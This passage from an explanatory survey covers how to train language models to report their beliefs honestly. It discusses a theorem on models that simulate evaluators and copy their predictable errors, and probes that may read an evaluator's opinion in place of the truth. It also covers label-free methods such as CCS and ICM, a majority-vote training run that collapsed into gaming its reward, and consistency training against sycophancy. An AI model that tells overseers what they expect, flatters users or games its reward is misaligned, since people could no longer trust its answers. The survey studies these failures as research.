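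The theorem covers only training methods whose rewards depend on what developers can observe, which for most models means the answers and not the beliefs behind them. It also assumes that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. These two assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice, so it is more worrying that the theorem finds it impossible even then. A real model might have no internal notion that corresponds to "sunny", which would make it hard even to define an honest answer.

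The second premise offers a way to avoid the problem in some fields. If an evaluator is right in every situation the model will face, predicting the evaluator is the same as telling the truth. A sound proof checker comes close to this for the claims it can confirm, but human judges and reference texts don't.

### What happens when the labels contain mistakes

Real labels contain errors, and Friedl and colleagues have a second theorem for that case, with a stronger conclusion. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally in training is dishonest. Suppose the developers label the sunshine questions by guessing from the temperature instead of borrowing the recorder. A model that reports its beliefs is then marked wrong on every cold, clear day. If 2% of the training questions are about such days, the honest model scores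 98% and the simulator scores 100%, so training favours the simulator.

Only predictable mistakes have this effect. If a labeller presses the wrong button at random one time in ten, the model can't predict which labels will be wrong, so its best strategy is still to give the answer it believes is true. Careless errors like these largely cancel out over many labels, but a shared misconception produces consistent errors that the model can learn to reproduce. Developers therefore have good reason to worry more about misconceptions than about careless raters.

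A developer could respond by training only on questions where the evaluators are almost certainly right. That removes most of the direct incentive to simulate the evaluators. But the model then gets no practice on the questions that matter here, where people are uncertain, and the developer has to hope that honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

### When rewarding the truth does produce honesty

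Friedl and colleagues also give conditions under which truth labels do reward honest answers. In their example, a football referee decides whether a player was offside by relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. After the match, an infallible video review checks every decision, and the referee is paid for each correct one. His probability of being paid for a decision is 0.99 if he follows the linesmen and 0.01 if he contradicts them. He therefore does best by saying what he believes, even though 1% of his honest calls will be wrong. If the review also gave the wrong verdict at random one time in ten, he would still do better by following the linesmen, with a probability of 0.892 compared with 0.108.

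This is compatible with the finding that truth labels can weaken honesty training when they contradict a model's beliefs, because the referee makes each decision before learning the result. A model that sees the same question many times in training, or copies an answer someone else has written, can instead learn what to say without relying on its own belief.

Honest and truthful answers coincide completely only if two further conditions hold. First, the model's observations must be enough to determine the right answer. The referee whose linesmen are occasionally wrong doesn't meet this condition. Second, the model must be capable enough to draw the right conclusion. Another referee has perfect linesmen but overrules them because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes. He is honest but mistaken, although he had all the information he needed.

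The proof builds on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a model which performs well under many changes to its environment must have learned roughly how that environment works. As the reward it misses falls, the errors in its probabilities shrink in proportion. If the observations determine the answer, an ideal reasoner would give the right answer a probability of 1, and a model whose probabilities are off by at most 0.3 would give it at least 0.7, more than all the alternatives combined. Once the error is below one half, the model's best guess is always right, so reporting it honestly means telling the truth.

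This result holds only under some technical restrictions, one of which is that the model's answer must not affect anything else that determines its reward. A famous investor's forecast can break this restriction by moving the price it predicts. The result also describes only which answers earn the most reward where an accurate check exists. It doesn't show that a model will keep giving its best guess after the checking stops.

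The same limitation applies to scoring rules that reward accurate confidence. They work when someone later compares the stated probability with the outcome and sets the reward accordingly. Friedl and colleagues compare them to sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer will hand it over to the winner. A user who asks a chatbot a question wants an honest answer but has no such reward to offer.

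### How much the theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues say in their abstract that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. The formal theorem is narrower because it assumes that training doesn't favour one model with a perfect score over another, and so could produce any of them. If one of them is a simulator, training could produce it, so the conclusion is not very surprising. The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show whether the chance of getting a simulator is 90% or one in a million.

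The same reasoning applies to any skill. Training a model on sums with up to five digits doesn't rule out that it will get longer sums wrong. Nobody concludes that models can't learn addition, because training tends to find simple general rules and anyone can test the model on longer sums. For latent knowledge, only the first reason applies, because a simulator would answer differently from a model that reports what it knows only on questions whose answers nobody can check.

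Much therefore depends on which kind of model training tends to produce, and there are reasonable arguments both ways. An honest model has to understand the weather and report it. A simulator needs the same understanding plus a model of how evaluators judge the weather, including their mistakes, which seems more complicated to learn. But language models learn to predict what people write before learning to answer questions, so they may already have a good model of the evaluator. Many questions also involve vague human concepts, such as whether a plan is "safe". To answer them correctly, a model has to learn how people think, which is most of what it needs to predict their judgments.

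General honesty training made the censored Qwen3 models reveal many more of the facts they had been withholding, which is some evidence that honesty can generalize. But people already knew those facts, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do with knowledge that no evaluator has.

Developers can approximate that case in an experiment. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct, and is then given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. An experimenter could plant such bugs and so know the right answers when the engineer does not. If the model reports the planted bugs, it has learned more than the engineer's opinion. That would be evidence about what training tends to produce, but weaker evidence about a model that can find bugs the experimenter would also miss.

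### Looking inside the model

Another response is to base the reward on the model's internals as well as its behaviour. The honest model and the simulator give the same answers in training, but they compute them differently. On the cold winter day, both represent a clear sky, but only the simulator then predicts what the evaluator would think. If a developer could read the representation of the sky, they could compare it with the model's answer and reward a match. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback, and their theorem doesn't apply to a reward that depends on the model's internals.

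But researchers usually fit their probes to labelled examples, so the ambiguity moves from the model to the probe. In the summer with the recorder, "the sun was shining" and "the evaluator will say the sun was shining" are true on exactly the same days, so a probe fitted to those days could have learned to read either one. The ambiguity may be easier to deal with in a probe, which is much simpler than a model. A developer can also collect examples on which an evaluator is known to be wrong and discard any probe that agrees with the evaluator on them. This works only for known kinds of mistakes, because developers can't collect such examples for mistakes that people don't know they make.

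### Designs meant to be honest from the start

Some researchers would rather not train a model to please an evaluator at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would not pursue goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions from what those theories imply, with explicit probabilities. The hope is that a system built to explain observations would not favour answers because people like them.

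In the weather example, such a system would treat the developers' opinion about sunshine as another fact to explain. It could conclude that the sun was probably shining and that the developers probably think otherwise. This is an attractive answer to the problem of biased labels, because the system would model predictable mistakes instead of imitating them.

Friedl and colleagues reply that their results apply equally to systems without goals, and name Scientist AI as an example. Their theorem requires only a system trained to answer questions and a training method that can't distinguish between two ways of answering them. Scientist AI avoids the problem only if its design makes that distinction. If the designers build in a variable for sunshine and always read the answer from it, they have fixed what the answer refers to. But a system that knows more than its designers will probably have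 to invent many of its own variables. Someone would then have to work out which of them means "the sun was shining" and which means "a person would say so", usually by comparing them with labelled days.

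## Training on consistency without labels

When nobody can supply reliable labels, a developer can reward a model for making judgements that are consistent with one another. True claims never contradict each other, so if two judgements do, at least one must be wrong. But false claims can also be consistent with one another, so a method without labels needs some other way to tell them from true ones.

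### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe without labels. The developer takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The language model processes both versions. The probe then turns the model's internal activity into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true. Fitting the probe means minimising

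(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own, it would allow a probe that says 50% to everything, so the second term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The probe could also pass the consistency test by reading only the last word, because "Yes" and "No" are opposites too. To prevent this, the developer subtracts the average activity of all the "Yes" versions from the activity of each one, and does the same for "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this removes the most prominent difference between the versions, but the next most prominent one need not reflect the model's knowledge.

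The original argument for CCS was that few features other than truth behave so consistently when a claim is negated. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) disputed this. Suppose each prompt mentions what a character, Alice, thinks. A probe that tracks whether Alice would agree can give 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation, or the reverse, so its loss is zero, the same as for a perfect truth probe. Experiments confirmed that CCS can pick out a character's opinion instead of the right answer. What a human evaluator would say is also consistent under negation, so CCS can't rule out a probe that predicts the evaluator.

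The loss also doesn't show which answers are true, because it stays the same if every "true" is swapped with "false". Researchers usually choose whichever of the two assignments scores better on labelled data.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization scores a set of labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a much stronger requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a whole set of claims as true or false, and looks for labels that the model could predict from each other. The score of a set is

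U = α × (mutual predictability) − (contradictions).

To calculate mutual predictability, a program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is never above zero, and it is close to zero when the labels follow a pattern the model can use to predict them. The number α sets how much mutual predictability counts, and Wen and colleagues usually start with a value of 50.

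Consider four claims, which name Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia, and Ottawa and Toronto as the capital of Canada. The developer adds the rule that exactly one claim about each country is true. With made-up but plausible probabilities, four possible sets of labels score as follows:

| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictions | Score |
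|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Ottawa | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| Sydney, Toronto | 0.70 | 0 | −71 |
| Canberra, Toronto | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| All four | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The calculation for the first row is 50 × 4 × ln 0.90 ≈ −21. The labels in that row follow one idea, that the true claims name capitals. Those in the second row follow another, that the true claims name the largest city, but this model is less likely to infer that idea from the labels. The third row mixes the two ideas, so the hidden label is hard to predict from the others.

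The last row has the best score, even though it breaks the rule for both countries. Labelling everything "true" is a very easy pattern to continue, and the penalty of 4 is too small to outweigh that, even though the formula counts each clashing pair twice, once in each order. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly.

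### The search

A set of 1,000 claims has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM therefore builds up a good one gradually:

1. Pick eight claims, label them at random, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label. Unlabelled claims that are logically related to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable after seeing the others.
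4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the clashing pair and keep the one with the best score.
5. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher. If the score has dropped by an amount d, keep it anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

Step 5 lets the search escape from a mediocre set that no single change would improve. With the published settings, the search accepts a five-point drop about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth. Because the search can return to earlier claims, it can also correct a bad start. When all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

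The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels, or puts them in its prompt as examples.

### What the method achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four kinds of judgement. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model judged whether a given solution was correct. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model chose the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The last task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the rest. The table gives accuracy after training on each kind of label, except for the last column, which gives the accuracy of a CCS probe.

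| Task | Correct labels | Crowd workers' labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

Training with ICM came within about one point of the accuracy from training on correct labels, on every task where the researchers had them. Without any training or examples, the same models had been near chance on maths and Alpaca and about 60% accurate on TruthfulQA. The gender task is the closest to a case where the model is more accurate than its labellers. Five human annotators reached only about 60%, so training on their judgements would have taught the model to do worse than it could.

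The Alpaca test labels came from a majority vote among four people, so ICM predicted a group's opinion better than training on one person's labels did. That is useful for building a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the model had found a truth the raters had missed.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted until both sets were equally accurate. ICM's labels worked considerably better. The researchers suspect this is because the labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. That would be consistent with the finding that admissions matching a model's beliefs train honesty better than admissions that contradict them.

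ICM depends on a capable model that already has the right concept. On TruthfulQA, it did moderately worse than training on correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama but about as well with the larger one. In another test, the researchers invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they asked only which of two poems was better, ICM did no better than guessing. The pretrained model did not associate good poems with the sun, so even one labelled example would have helped more than making its labels more coherent.

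For a larger test, they labelled 5,000 pairs of answers with a version of ICM that fine-tunes the model on most of the data and has it relabel the rest. They trained a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet on these labels, then used it to train an assistant. The assistant's average score from one of Anthropic's production reward models matched that of an assistant trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. This comparison did not check whether the assistants' answers were factually correct. When they tested the Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

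### Why a consistent falsehood scores just as well

ICM's formula doesn't include the facts. In the example with four cities, the correct labels scored higher than the "largest city" labels only because the model gave them higher probabilities. If a model gave every label in both sets a probability of 0.90, both sets would score −21. A weaker model that always treats a country's largest city as its capital might give the "largest city" labels higher probabilities, and ICM would then choose Sydney and Toronto as capitals. Adding more claims of the same kind wouldn't help, because Istanbul and New York would fit the "largest city" pattern too.

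*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical chatbot in 1543 that learned from church texts and is asked about Copernicus. If the chatbot believes that the sun goes round the earth, saying so is honest. Its beliefs about scripture, the Pope's announcements and the heavens would also support each other, so a coherence objective would mark heliocentrism as inconsistent with the rest.

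*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains when the method should succeed. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the whole set. The paper proves that combining coherence with some labelled examples guarantees a minimum accuracy, which rises as the pretrained model assigns a higher probability to the full set of correct answers. On this account, the supervision in "unsupervised" methods comes from pretraining on an enormous amount of human writing.

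This explains how ICM could do so well on TruthfulQA, a test designed around popular errors. The text a large model learns from also contains many corrections of those errors, and the model has apparently learned to tell the errors from the corrections. ICM may not work as well on errors that hardly anyone has corrected in writing, and human labellers would miss those too.

Coherence can also override the model's view of individual questions. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The others never use it, and split evenly between mustard and something else on burgers, and between ketchup and something else on fries. Mayonnaise is then the least likely answer for each food alone, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the four combinations without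 it, so it is the most coherent answer. Reconsidering a belief because it clashes with others is often sensible, but a model trained this way may give answers that it would have considered less likely if asked one question at a time.

### Truth or the most prominent pattern

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether label-free methods can identify the truth when another feature of the data stands out more. They tested CCS and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. They also tested probes fitted to labels for the much easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

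First they added distractions to pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The social cue did the most damage and is also the most likely to appear in real conversations.

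The next experiment used LIAR, a collection of political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt was about whether the statements were correct, this was still true of nearly every method. A developer who saw only the prompt about correctness and a method's answers could have mistaken a detector of political leaning for a detector of truth.

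The methods also had trouble identifying questions without a factual answer. Given a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, a good method would make high-confidence predictions about the maths and low-confidence predictions about the opinions. All of the methods had about the same confidence on both.

Label-free methods can also fail when nearly all of the examples are of one kind, as when a developer is looking for rare sabotage. Canavan and colleagues trained such methods on data that was at least 99% safe, then had them separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe fitted to number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Training on a few truth labels from a trivially easy subject can therefore work better than training on a large unlabelled set from the right subject.

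They did not test fine-tuning on ICM's labels, and the experiments with distracting cues used an 8-billion-parameter model, a size at which ICM was already weaker. Larger models may do better, but a developer with no labels could not notice such a failure. Good results on ordinary benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method is safe to use where nobody can check it.

Higher coherence may not make models more accurate on harder questions either. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends mutual predictability to free-form answers and finds that it correlates with how highly people rate different models. Training models for mutual predictability improved very few other measures. Forecasts became more accurate only when the training used forecasting outcomes.

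### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning can also use agreement as its reward. The model answers a question many times and earns a point for each answer that matches the most common one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, with 32 answers to each problem. On two of three training sets, the model's best results on new problems matched those of training with correct answers. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model's own confidence instead of a vote in *Confidence Is All You Need*, and report a gain of 21.2 percentage points on a standard maths test after at most 20 training steps.

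On the third set, about 17,000 competition problems, the model of Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as training continued. It answered almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. This earned the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. Training with correct answers kept improving the model past that point.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows why such rewards eventually stop improving a model. On any single question, these rewards strengthen whatever answer the model already favours. If a model answers "Sydney" 70% of the time, a majority vote over its answers will nearly always pick Sydney. In the idealised formula with β = 1, one round of training raises "Sydney" to 86%, the next to 95%, and the fifth to 99.7%, while "Canberra" falls from 25% to 0.2%.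 *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that a majority-vote reward drives the most common answer towards certainty, whether or not it is right.

He and colleagues checked this by training a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model only became surer of its first answer. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. They then compared five rewards on a large set of problems and found three patterns of failure:

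- Majority voting and one measure of certainty declined slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra word lowers the total probability.
- Two rewards for low uncertainty per word led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise found that only a maths-specialised model trained on maths stayed stable under majority voting. Rewarding certainty made even that model collapse after about 200 steps.

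This kind of training also makes repeated sampling less useful for spotting guesses, because a model that has learned to agree with itself will repeat its guesses as consistently as answers based on its knowledge.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Votes seem to do more than reinforce existing answers, since some models get better at problems where their usual answer is wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on single problems where the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and it still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

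*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers the most convincing explanation so far. A training step combines the updates from hundreds of questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of the wrong votes therefore depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. If they don't, they mostly cancel out, while the right votes reinforce a shared habit of sound reasoning.

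They tested this by corrupting correct labels in two ways and measuring the direction of the resulting update. A score of 1 means the same direction as the update from correct labels, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Flipping about 20% of the labels at random left the score at 1, within the margin of error. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping about 30% that way reduced it to −0.13, a slightly opposite direction. Updates from majority-vote labels scored 1, within the margin of error, on all five models tested, so the mistakes in those labels on maths problems behaved like random ones.

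Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where many questions share the same error, as with widespread misconceptions. For example, a model that confuses capitals with largest cities would cast wrong votes on Australia, Canada and Turkey that all support the same mistake. Systematic human labellers also repeat the same error across questions, whereas the errors of careless labellers are unrelated.

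Even on maths, correct answers taught the model something that votes did not. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 20 steps with each reward and tested it on 500 new problems:

| Improvement in accuracy (percentage points) | Majority votes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| The most common of 64 answers | 2.6 | 9.9 |

The most common of 64 answers from a model is a good estimate of what it believes. Training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give that answer reliably, while training on correct answers also changed many of its beliefs. These runs were too short to reach the collapse that other researchers saw. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, which can improve at maths even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, so other models may gain less.

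### The same answer under pressure

Consistency is a better target when a developer already knows that some difference between two prompts, such as the wording of a question, shouldn't matter. In Co-Reward, a method from He and colleagues, an answer earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a reworded version. This discourages answers that depend on phrasing. But a false answer that stays the same under every rewording, such as Sydney as the capital of Australia, still earns both points.

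A user's unsupported opinion shouldn't change a factual answer either. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore such opinions:

1. The model answers a plain multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers add a remark to the question in which the user favours a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
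3. They fine-tune the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

A second version of the training penalises differences in the model's internal activity between the two prompts, measured over the text they share. The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was not in the training data.

| Model | Before training | Matching answers | Matching internal activity |
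|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models gained roughly 10 to 15 points, and their accuracy on ordinary exam questions mostly held steady or rose slightly. Gemini had less room to improve, and lost 1.2 points of exam accuracy with the first version and 2.5 with the second. These results came from training each model on its own answers. When the researchers instead trained Gemini on answers that the much older GPT-3.5 had written for the same purpose, its exam accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

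This is one of the clearest examples of training on a model's own beliefs. The model's answer to the plain question serves as the estimate of its belief, and training rewards the model for giving the same answer when the user would prefer a different one. This addresses the gap between what the model believes and what it says, without changing the belief. The method still depends on labels, because the researchers needed the answer key to choose a wrong option for the user to suggest.

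It also assumes that the model behaves well on the plain question. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could become consistently unsafe. It could also become consistently wrong. If the model thinks the capital is Sydney and a user says it is Canberra, training for consistency favours "Sydney". Since the users in the training data are always wrong, a model could also learn to disregard users who are right.

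To avoid this, *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, 2026) separates pressure from evidence. The training data pairs each neutral question with versions in which a user of greater or lesser authority pushes for an answer, and varies which side the supporting text favours. The model earns separate rewards for resisting the pressure and for following the text. On a sycophancy test with forms of pressure not used in training, this reduced the model's tendency to adopt a suggested answer by up to 17 points. One of the five parts of the reward is factual correctness, so this method again needs truth labels.
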